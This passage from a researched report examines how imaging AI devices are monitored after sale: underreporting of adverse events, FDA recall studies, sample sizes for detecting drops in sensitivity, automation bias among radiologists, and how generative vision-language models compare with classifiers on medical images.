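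Only 18 reports in that analysis involved problems with how people used the devices, but 10 of them described harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about problems with the device itself. Five reports came from people whose consumer heart monitor had shown a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. The product looks for irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, as its label states. At least one person delayed getting help because of the reading. The manufacturer classed these events as user error, which it could do only because the product had a stated intended use.

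### Hundreds of products without a report

The consultancy Hardian Health searched for reports about stand-alone AI software, meaning programs sold without equipment. It found ten product types, covering 244 devices, with no adverse event reports and no recalls. The devices include 83 radiology triage products, 32 that detect and diagnose suspected cancers, and 9 that look for fractures. Hardian Health describes all 244 as radiology devices, but 18 are for endoscopy and 2 are for pathology.

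Babic and colleagues had found two reports about triage software, one of a malfunction and one of an injury. The difference between zero and two probably comes from how each search matched reports to products. It hardly affects the conclusion, because both numbers are tiny for software meant to speed up the treatment of strokes and bleeding.

The number of reports about a product depends on three quantities:

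reports = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures that someone reports

MAUDE provides only the total number of reports. Suppose hospitals have run a triage program on a million scans and MAUDE has two reports about it. The program may have failed twice, with both failures reported. Or it may have failed on 2 percent of the scans, which is 20,000 times, with one failure in 10,000 reported. MAUDE would contain two reports in either case. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses, which MAUDE doesn't contain. Even with that number, the share of failures that were reported would remain unknown.

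Comparisons over time have the same weakness. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a news investigation from February 2026, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. If reports become more frequent after such a change, the AI may have made the device worse, but surgeons may also be using the device more often or be quicker to suspect it.

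A low value for any quantity in the formula could explain the lack of reports about radiology software: hospitals may hardly use it, it may rarely fail, or people may not report its failures.

Low use is plausible for many individual products, given Harrison.ai's low estimate of overall use and the lack of insurance payment. Hardian Health doubts that low use explains why there are so few reports, because American radiologists can easily name the algorithms they use. A rough calculation supports that doubt, at least for the products as a group. At 40 head scans a day, with bleeding in one scan out of ten, the head CT program would miss about 146 bleeds a year at one hospital. If only 1 percent of those misses led to a report, that hospital would produce one or two reports a year. A group of 83 triage products could have produced two reports or none in several years only if the products were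 almost entirely unused or if far fewer than 1 percent of misses led to a report.

Independent tests, such as the Stockholm comparison of bleeding detectors, show that the software's wrong answers are not rare. These errors may seldom hurt anyone, because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. That probably explains some of the missing injury reports, but not the missing malfunction reports, unless companies treat every miss as part of the product's normal operation.

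The remaining explanation, low reporting, is probably the main one. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons that problems with all kinds of medical devices go unreported: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is not customary. A missed finding is especially easy to blame on the radiologist alone. Even doctors who use imaging AI often don't know the rules well. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which only 29 percent of respondents who deployed AI considered themselves familiar with the rules for medical devices and for monitoring them after sale. The survey concerned European rules, so it is only indirect evidence about the United States.

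HeartFlow's record is the strongest evidence that most other companies underreport. Hardian Health counted 137 reports and no recalls for its product. The number of reports is high because the company regularly reviews its results and tells the FDA about possible false negatives. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning program, also reported small problems more than 90 times. HeartFlow's errors may matter more than those of a triage program, since doctors use its results to decide on treatment. Still, this one product is unlikely to fail far more often than 83 triage products combined. More likely, HeartFlow looks for failures and reports them, and most other companies don't.

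The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that cleared imaging AI has been reliable. One would expect few reports about a reliable product, but also about an unreliable one whose users and maker seldom report problems.

### Other ways of collecting reports

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance in healthcare. In the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

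These percentages are not failure rates, because respondents did not say how many outputs they had seen. The tools they encountered most often were programs that write up notes from conversations with patients, decision support in electronic records, and chatbots, so the survey is a poor guide to radiology. Perhaps the most revealing result is that 35 percent were unsure whether they had encountered an AI error. If so many people in charge of safety don't know, a system that relies on staff reports will miss many errors.

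ECRI has also extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free, confidential service dating from 1972, to cover AI. ECRI asks for reports of wrong outputs and unsafe behavior whether or not they affected a patient, so a radiologist could report a bleed that the AI missed without first deciding whether the miss counts as a malfunction. ECRI's staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and alert manufacturers and regulators to hazards. More than 300 clinical facilities report device problems through the FDA's own network, MedSun, according to an FDA (2026) newsletter. These networks can raise the share of failures that get reported, but they still depend on staff noticing the failures.

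Babic and colleagues propose that companies send the FDA an update every three months if anything relevant has changed. The update would cover significant changes to the training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use the product. Companies would also check whether similar patients get similar results and how accuracy differs between groups. Hardian Health proposes a button in the software for reporting an error with one click. A count of the scans each product has processed would also be useful, and software could keep it automatically. Finding out how many results were wrong takes more work, and some hospitals have set up monitoring programs to do it.

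### What counts as a recall

A correction or removal counts as a recall only if the FDA believes the product breaks the law and would take legal action over it (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years*). Companies start nearly all recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one if a company fails to act on a dangerous device.

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger. Class I recalls are the most serious, with a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death, and class III recalls are unlikely to involve any harm. (Device classes run in the opposite direction.)

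Three studies counted recalls of devices on the FDA's AI list:

| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 | 5.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 | 4.8% |

The figures differ mainly because the studies used different versions of the list, closing dates and ways of matching recalls to devices. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues, but the article mentions no specific error. In all three studies, roughly one device in twenty has had a recall.

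### Testing before sale and the risk of recall

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Those companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the 182 recall events.

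Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may push public companies to launch products too early. A simpler possible explanation is that large public companies make most of the world's scanners, which can break in ways that software can't. Companies can also often support a new scanner with engineering tests instead of a clinical study. Lee and colleagues adjusted their results for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether a device included hardware. Some of the apparent effect of missing validation could therefore come from differences between scanners and software.

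*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did take hardware into account. Companies recalled 14 of the 664 stand-alone software products (2.1 percent) and 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with equipment (12.1 percent). The combined devices were about a quarter of the total but two-thirds of those recalled. With other characteristics held constant, their recall rate was 4.45 times that of stand-alone software (95 percent credible interval 1.92 to 10.66).

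Before adjustment, missing evidence looked important in this study too. Companies recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a published clinical study, 7.8 percent of those with an explicit statement that no study had been done, and 7.2 percent of those with no information either way. After adjustment, devices with no information had a recall rate only 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect, or even a slightly lower risk.

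Ren and colleagues nevertheless present missing information as one of the most significant factors. They counted a factor as raising the risk if their model gave at least an 80 percent probability that it did, which is a lenient standard. But their method may understate the effect, because it shrinks weak associations toward zero and adjusts for problems that users or companies reported after sale. If poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides part of poor testing's effect on recalls. The two studies make it plausible that untested devices have more recalls, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

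Lee and colleagues found that 43 percent of recall events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which inflates this percentage. But when Lee and colleagues allowed for the devices' different ages, they estimated that about 3.4 percent had a recall in the first year and another 3.1 percent over the next two years combined. So the risk still seems highest soon after clearance, when hospitals start using a device on their own patients and equipment.

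### Why recalls are a poor measure of a model

Most recalls have little to do with whether a model's answers are correct. Lin and colleagues listed why each of the 40 devices in their study was recalled. The reasons include a short battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and lubricating grease that left spots on head images. Low sensitivity is the listed reason for only one of the 40.

Lin and colleagues attributed 75 percent of the 113 recalls in their study to software, a category much broader than the AI model. In some cases, the software could flip an image, bring up a different patient's scan for comparison, or fail to start on time. Any of these faults could seriously harm a patient, but they could also occur in a program without AI. Chen and colleagues found that "software design" was the stated cause of 68 of 162 recalls of AI devices (42 percent). Companies supply these explanations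 themselves, and they were still investigating a further 23 percent of the recalls.

A weak model may also give no grounds for a recall, because the legal test is whether the product violates the law, not whether a competitor's product is better. A hospital could use the weakest bleeding detector in Stockholm for years without seeing a recall notice, unless its missed bleeds contradict what its maker told the FDA or the maker decides to correct it. The low recall rate for stand-alone software mainly reflects its lack of physical parts, so it is weak evidence that the models are accurate.

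Recalls and adverse event reports overlap, but less than a regulator would want. In the study by Lin and colleagues, companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with adverse event reports and only 26 of the 655 without any. Ren and colleagues searched European safety notices as well as MAUDE, and could not match any notice or report to 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

Companies can also correct software without a recall. Lee and colleagues left out updates not labeled as recalls. Such updates may be numerous, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 percent of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received new software versions. An update may add a feature, fix a harmless bug or replace a model that was missing too many bleeds, and the recall database doesn't show which. It also won't show that a new version is less accurate than the old one, unless someone notices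 and the company decides to correct it.

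## Monitoring in use, by statistics and by the radiologist

Adverse event reports and recalls rarely show that a program has become less accurate, so a hospital that wants to know has to count the program's errors itself. A common objection is that counting is unnecessary because a radiologist reads every scan and will catch the errors.

### Counting the misses

The hospital first needs a log that records, for every scan, the program's output, the software version, the scanner and its settings, and the patient's age and sex. It also has to keep the log long enough to use it. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital groups. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers collected one site's data too late, so they could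 analyze images and outputs only from the other site.

Next, the hospital must find out what the scans really showed. The radiologist's report is the cheapest source, but it may repeat the program's mistake if the radiologist saw the output first. A second reader who hasn't seen the output is better but costs more. Checking only the alerts doesn't help much, because the missed bleeds are among the scans without an alert. At the clinic where 2 percent of head scans show bleeding, the head CT program misses 2 bleeds per 1,000 scans, so someone would have to re-read about 440 scans without an alert to find one miss.

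Suppose the program's sensitivity was 90 percent at installation and the hospital wants to notice a fall to 85 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alert if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of an alert if the fall is real. The number of confirmed bleeds it needs is:

*n* = [1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 252

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. In 252 bleeds, the program would be expected to miss about 25 if its sensitivity is still 90 percent and about 38 if it has fallen to 85 percent. A sensible rule is to raise the alert at 34 misses.

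The hospital also has to scan enough patients to come across 252 bleeds. This table assumes 40 head scans a day:

| Fall in sensitivity | Bleeds needed | Scans needed if 10 percent show bleeding | Scans needed if 2 percent show bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 90 to 85 percent | 252 | 2,520 (9 weeks) | 12,600 (45 weeks) |
| From 90 to 75 percent | 33 | 330 (8 days) | 1,650 (6 weeks) |

So a hospital can detect a collapse in performance fairly quickly, but the clinic would need most of a year to detect a five-point fall, and it would have to confirm whether each of the 12,600 scans showed a bleed. This estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats the original 90 percent as exactly known. If the hospital has to estimate that figure from its own earlier scans, it needs about 540 bleeds from before the suspected change and 540 from after it. Frequent testing also causes false alerts,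 and a hospital should expect one for every 20 such tests it runs on programs that haven't changed.

Ten similar clinics that pooled their scans could collect 12,600 in about a month, but pooling can hide a local failure. If sensitivity fell from 90 to 75 percent at one clinic and stayed at 90 percent at the other nine, the pooled figure would fall only to 88.5 percent, a drop too small to alarm anyone.

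### Signals that do not need the truth

Checking whether a program's outputs are correct is slow and expensive, so most monitoring relies on indirect measures. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026, in an RSNA journal) recommends tracking whether a program's inputs and outputs stay stable, and how far its predictions have moved from those it made when the hospital installed it. If a measure crosses a threshold, staff investigate whether the model, the data or the connections between systems are at fault.

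In one example from the paper, a software update in week 6 affected the scans from a single scanner. The weekly divergence score, which is zero when two sets of predictions have the same distribution, crossed its threshold in week 7. Staff paused the triage program, fixed errors in how the system prepared the images, retested the program and turned it back on. By week 10 the score was back to normal. Staff didn't need to know which patients were ill to do any of this. The score works well for a sudden break like this one, but it shows only that predictions have changed, which could also happen because the patients have changed.

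Changes in the images are another possible signal. Luis and colleagues used a separate neural network to convert each X-ray into a list of numbers, and flagged the 78 of 898 X-rays that were most unlike the rest. Most of the 78 had a real problem, such as poor positioning, or showed an implant, so the method is useful for quality control. But the researchers set the threshold from the same 898 X-rays, in a way that would always flag a little under a tenth of them, so a hospital can't use the number flagged to tell whether its images are changing. Monitoring images also can't detect concept drift, where the right answer changes for the same images.

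Luis and colleagues also tracked how often each product reported each finding, using a cumulative sum chart. For every X-ray, a simple model uses the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the product is to report a given finding, such as a mass in the center of the chest. A running total goes up when the product reports the finding and down when it doesn't, and an unexpected result moves the total further than an expected one. If the total crosses a limit, the odds of a report have probably doubled. Another chart is used to detect whether the odds have halved. Reporting was stable for most findings, but the charts signaled a change for three findings from one product and one from the other. The researchers ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran, so some of these signals may be due to chance.

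A stable alert rate is weak evidence of stable accuracy when disease is rare. At the clinic with 2 percent bleeding, the head CT program raises 116 alerts per 1,000 scans, and if its sensitivity fell to 85 percent, it would raise 115. A change in the patients can also affect the alert rate more than a loss of accuracy does. At the hospital with 10 percent bleeding, the same drop in sensitivity would reduce alerts from 180 to 175 per 1,000 scans, but a rise in bleeding to 12 percent would increase them to 196 with no change in the program.

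A hospital can also track how often radiologists disagree with the software. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two sites to accept or reject the software's findings on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. At one site, experienced radiographers accepted about 72 percent throughout. At the other, senior trainee radiologists accepted about 70 percent at first, and the fitted trend reached about 83 percent by the last session.

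The products didn't change during that rise, though a manager might take it as a sign that the software was working better. The trainees were doing the reviews alongside their clinical duties, and they may have learned when to trust the software or may have started looking less carefully. Luis and colleagues say their design can't distinguish these two explanations, and no individual reader's trend was strong enough to rule out chance. If the software got worse while radiologists became less critical of it, the rate of disagreement might not change at all.

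### Who monitors now

The Mayo Clinic's *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more detailed published accounts of monitoring in practice. It describes 17 programs that the clinic built for its own radiologists and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Staff get automatic alerts about crashes, check charts weekly and review each program once a year. The team was formed in 2019 but began serious monitoring only in 2024.

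The weekly charts showed that two programs had stopped receiving scans. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the routing system no longer recognized it. Another program, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept failing, and specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch. That raised the median turnaround time from 19 to 44 minutes. Staff reported the failures one by one, and they seemed unrelated until the annual review found that they shared very large images and thin slices, which a new type of CT scanner often produced. The team stopped sending such scans to the program and began developing a new model.

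In all three cases the program produced no result, which is much easier to detect than a wrong result. Cook and colleagues say a person still has to look for wrong results to find them. Mayo also has its own engineers and full access to its models. Luis and colleagues point out that many hospitals lack the staff and computer systems for this kind of work.

The American College of Radiology runs Assess-AI, which monitors how algorithms perform in real use, and ARCH-AI, a quality program that covers how imaging departments acquire, use and monitor AI (*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes both). A shared registry could solve the problem of having too few cases at a single hospital, provided that hospitals also contribute the correct diagnoses for scans that triggered no alert.

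The FDA is still collecting ideas. On September 30, 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many devices are evaluated mainly by retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks which measures hospitals and companies use, where they get their data, what triggers a closer look, and what obstacles they face. It states that it proposes no policy changes. Comments closed on December 1, 2025.

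The American Hospital Association (AHA 2025) replied that the FDA should set risk-based standards for vendors and address the incentives and infrastructure that hold monitoring back. It also suggested adding fields to the adverse event form for unstable algorithms and for differences between the training data and the patients served. These fields would make the reports more informative, but someone would still have to detect the instability before reporting it.

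ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, announced on December 3, 2026, that it had won an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices (ECRI, 2026). Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said that ECRI would help develop a way to evaluate devices and was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable or contract value (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyze more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards.

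The FDA has paid ECRI to start closing the gap in national monitoring, but Yesil's claim that the gap "is now closing" overstates the progress so far. By Yesil's dates, useful results are unlikely before 2028, about thirty years after ImageChecker went on sale. How useful they are will depend largely on whether ECRI establishes the correct reading for a sample of scans or relies on substitutes such as alarm rates.

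### Does the radiologist catch the errors?

The best-known experiment on this question suggests that radiologists often follow the software when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

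| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to accept a computer's answer despite evidence against it is called automation bias. Experience reduced it, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The table compares the radiologists' results with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how they would have done without any. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

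*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, found a smaller effect. It compared 150 assessments made with correct AI risk estimates and 150 made with deliberately wrong ones. Residents chose the right patient management in 84.0 percent of assessments with correct estimates and 67.3 percent of those with wrong ones. Their BI-RADS ratings were right in 72.7 and 62.0 percent, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents early in their training accounted for most of the decline.

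Explaining AI predictions may not help clinicians catch the wrong ones. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a randomized experiment in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points from baseline. Showing clinicians an explanation of each prediction didn't reverse the drop.

The problem is also not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. The paper also summarizes a study in which wrong marks from older detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without the software.

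Other studies find that radiologists and software do better together. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate MRI exams with and without AI. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 94.3 to 96.8 percent and their specificity from 46.7 to 50.1 percent. In a prospective study of mammography, two radiologists read each exam as usual, and a third checked any that they had cleared but the AI had flagged. The added check found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The first two radiologists had decided before the AI's result came in, so a missing flag couldn't make them less careful.

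Software can also help experienced doctors. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung). It also concludes from earlier studies that junior doctors gain the most from correct advice and lose the most from wrong advice.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) comes closest to counting both effects directly. Eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. In 32 observations (0.6 percent), a diagnosis that was right without AI was wrong with it, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted the AI's error. Improvements were more common. The model was usually right, so the pathologists had few errors to adopt.

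These results are compatible. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 90 of 100 bleeds. With the head CT program, the radiologist finds nearly all the flagged bleeds but only 60 percent of the unflagged ones, because the lack of an alert is reassuring. These percentages are invented, but they show what happens if the program then gets worse and the radiologist's habits stay the same:

| | Flagged bleeds found | Unflagged bleeds found | Total found |
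|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | – | 90 of 100 |
| With the program at 90 percent sensitivity | 88 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 94 of 100 |
| With the program at 75 percent sensitivity | 73 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 88 of 100 |

At first the program helps, even though the radiologist has become worse at catching its errors. Once its accuracy declines, patients would be better off without it. A reader study done before sale would have measured the benefit correctly but missed the later harm. The program still needs monitoring when a person reviews its output, because the benefit of using the two together depends on how accurate the program still is.

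Radiologists sometimes overrule software, both when it is wrong and when it is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either AI or a radiologist gave the first opinion on a mammogram, and a second reader then decided. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of getting the case right were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent with a radiologist, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, so a hospital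 can't assume that a figure from someone else's experiment applies to its own staff.

Measuring the effect locally requires a good reference standard. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 to 65.3 percent with the AI's help. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then judged 23 of the 50 X-rays to be indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI had been trained on labels from the same public dataset, so a student who copied one of its mistakes could be scored as correct. The study is limited because its readers were students and its panel members often disagreed,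 but a hospital has the same problem if it scores its software against reports written with the software's help.

### What happens to rejected findings

Radiologists who catch an AI error often correct it only in the patient's report. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, Hugh Harvey of Hardian Health said that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in perhaps 5 to 10 percent of cases, many of them harmless. In his view, busy radiologists won't search a manual for an email address to report a single case (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). Some in the audience worried that a recorded disagreement with the AI could be used against them.

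One pilot project aims to add a "reject" button to the viewing software. Sergey Morozov, a consultant who described the project, stressed that someone has to check what radiologists reject. Mayo does this for some of its programs. For four of them, radiologists can accept a result, send it for correction or reject it. For three programs that outline structures, the team keeps the corrected outlines, compares them with the originals to find causes of failure, and can use them to develop later models.

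Harvey suggested looking at trends in radiologists' disagreements with the AI. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with it, the AI is probably at fault, and if only one does, that radiologist may be the problem. This is reasonable for obvious errors, but automation bias makes it risky to blame the one who disagrees, who may be the only one still reading the scans independently.

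A reject button also records only false alarms, because when the head CT program misses a bleed there is no alert to reject. To find bleeds that the program missed but radiologists reported, a hospital has to compare the radiologists' reports with the program's outputs, which language software can do automatically. The hospital learns of bleeds that both missed only if someone re-reads the scan or the patient returns.

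Schabacker argues that a hospital using AI to help read X-rays can require a clinician to look at every image, but if the clinician only glances at it, the hospital doesn't learn how often reviewers catch serious errors. He wants hospitals to decide in advance what the reviewer must check, how to audit the checking, and who has the authority to switch the software off.

The audit becomes harder if the software reports some scans without a radiologist, because those scans have no human report to compare with its output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal. If one in 440 of those X-rays shows a serious finding, the same rate as at the clinic with few bleeds, radiologists who re-read 1,000 of them would find two or three.

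## How generative models perform on medical images

Cleared imaging AI has a weaker record than people usually assume when they contrast it with generative models, but generative models could still be worse. *Foundation models for radiology* (2026), a review, lists varying outputs and fabricated content among the main concerns about large general models. Both problems occur, but only a comparison can show whether a generative model makes more mistakes than a classifier doing the same job.

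### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives both models the same scans and scores them against the same reference standard, as in the Stockholm comparison of three bleeding detectors. Disease should also be about as common in the test as in practice, because a model that answers in words may tend to give one answer whatever the scan shows. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In one set of 452 questions, the finding was always present, and a language model that received the questions without the X-rays got 91.8 percent right because it nearly always answered "yes". On another 1,400 questions, where "yes" was correct a little under half the time, it got 46.4 percent right.

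The answers also have to take the same form, such as "yes" or "no". But if testers reduce a draft report to "bleeding" or "no bleeding", they ignore everything else in it, so they need to count invented content separately. If a model's output varies for the same scan, they also need to run it several times on each scan.

Few studies meet all these conditions, and those that come closest mostly test research models.

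### Software that makes the picture

Many of the hundred or so cleared devices that generate data don't fit this kind of comparison. For example, a network that reconstructs an MRI scan from incomplete measurements doesn't give a diagnosis. It fills the gaps with what is likely based on its training scans, so it could smooth away a small, unusual lesion or turn noise into something that looks like a blood vessel. To count such errors, researchers would have to take the complete scan as well, have radiologists read both versions without knowing which was which, and compare the diagnoses. Hospitals have little reason to do this routinely, because they use the software to avoid taking the complete scan.

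When a classifier misses a lesion or marks a false one, the radiologist can still look at the image and disagree. But if a reconstruction network has erased a lesion, the radiologist, any detection program and any later auditor all work from the same altered image. Clearance and a lack of reported injuries are weak evidence that such erasures are rare, for the same reasons as with triage software. The record of reconstruction devices is therefore not enough to determine whether generative models are less reliable, even though some of these devices have been on sale for years.

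### One model with two kinds of output

A more revealing test compares two nearly identical models that answer differently. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model, with Clef, a version of Qwen fine-tuned to return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. They made Qwen answer with a single letter and used the probabilities it assigned to the letters. They did not train either model for the tasks.

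| Task | AUC, Clef | AUC, Qwen | "Yes" answers, Clef | "Yes" answers, Qwen | Correct share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 findings on 100 chest CT scans | 0.749 | 0.668 | 19% | 88% | 17% |
| Lines and tubes on 500 chest X-rays | 0.812 | 0.766 | 3% | 65% | 13% |
| Severity of motion blur on 436 brain MRI scans | 0.625 | 0.709 | – | – | – |

Clef ranked cases better than Qwen on two of the image tasks and worse on one. The two models performed equally or nearly equally on the other four tasks, three of which used only text. Their decisions differed much more than their rankings. Qwen reported 88 percent of the CT findings it was asked about as present, when only 17 percent were. Clef's probabilities were also much better calibrated. On the CT scans, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.07 for Clef and 0.44 for Qwen.

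These results favor the closed output, but the fine-tuning changed the model as well as the form of its answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the output. The method also exaggerated Qwen's bias toward "yes" on CT, because the researchers showed each model about 48 slices per scan, one at a time, and used the highest probability from any slice. Clef was well calibrated, but its answers still weren't safe to use. It answered "yes" so rarely for lines and tubes that it must have missed roughly three-quarters or more of those present. Both models would need a new threshold for each finding.

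*The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in accuracy. It compared three decision models, including Clef, with generative models of the same families on 32 text and image tasks, using 100 cases per task. The generative models scored 3 to 5 points higher on balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight however common it is. Unlike Erickson and Salehi, Yang and colleagues left the generative models' reasoning at its default settings, and those models took 11 to 76 times as long to answer. The generative models' advantage was smaller on images, where one pair of models differed by only 0.4 points, a gap that could easily be chance.

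In the same study, Yang and colleagues compared the best of their four decision models with published scores on the same data for 35 imaging tasks. The decision model matched or beat the published score on only 8 tasks, and the median shortfall was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance also varied widely between tasks. The best AUC was 0.90 for bleeding on head CT, but 0.59 for neck fractures and 0.54 for blood clots in the lungs, barely better than guessing.

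These models only return probabilities for a fixed list of answers, so they cannot describe an operation or an earlier scan that never happened. They still did badly on many images. Like a chat assistant, they were not trained for the particular task.

### Classifiers and general-purpose models on the same cases

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a conventional classifier, which used a simple statistical model for each finding, built on features from an image network called RAD-DINO. On 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, it had the highest balanced accuracy of any system, at 68.5 percent. The three vision-language models that made meaningful use of the image scored between 62.3 and 68.5 percent. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists got 86 and 82 percent right, while the AI systems got between 50 and 73 percent. The classifier beat the best generative models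 by much less than the radiologists beat all of them.

The classifier was a research model, so it doesn't represent a marketed product. *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* did test a dedicated tool, ECG Buddy, against ChatGPT and Gemini at detecting heart attacks from the same electrocardiogram images. ECG Buddy was accurate and reproducible, while the chatbots did worse than emergency physicians. This is indirect evidence about scans, because an electrocardiogram is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The result is consistent with *Lost in the Hype* (2026), which cites several studies in which medical multimodal models did worse than conventional networks at classifying images.

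General-purpose models are improving quickly, so older scores are a poor guide to current performance. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that the best model, GPT-5, was 30 percent accurate on difficult cases, compared with 83 percent for board-certified radiologists. Within months, Gemini 3 Pro reached 57 percent on the same test, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

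The second version of the exam, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, tested 16 models on 200 cases. Each model rated its confidence and could answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly as many right answers as the radiologists, so the gap is now largely in recognizing when to answer "I don't know". The exam is a poor measure of performance on routine scans, since even the radiologists earned less than half the points. The test included GPT-5.6, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, so the best current score may be higher.

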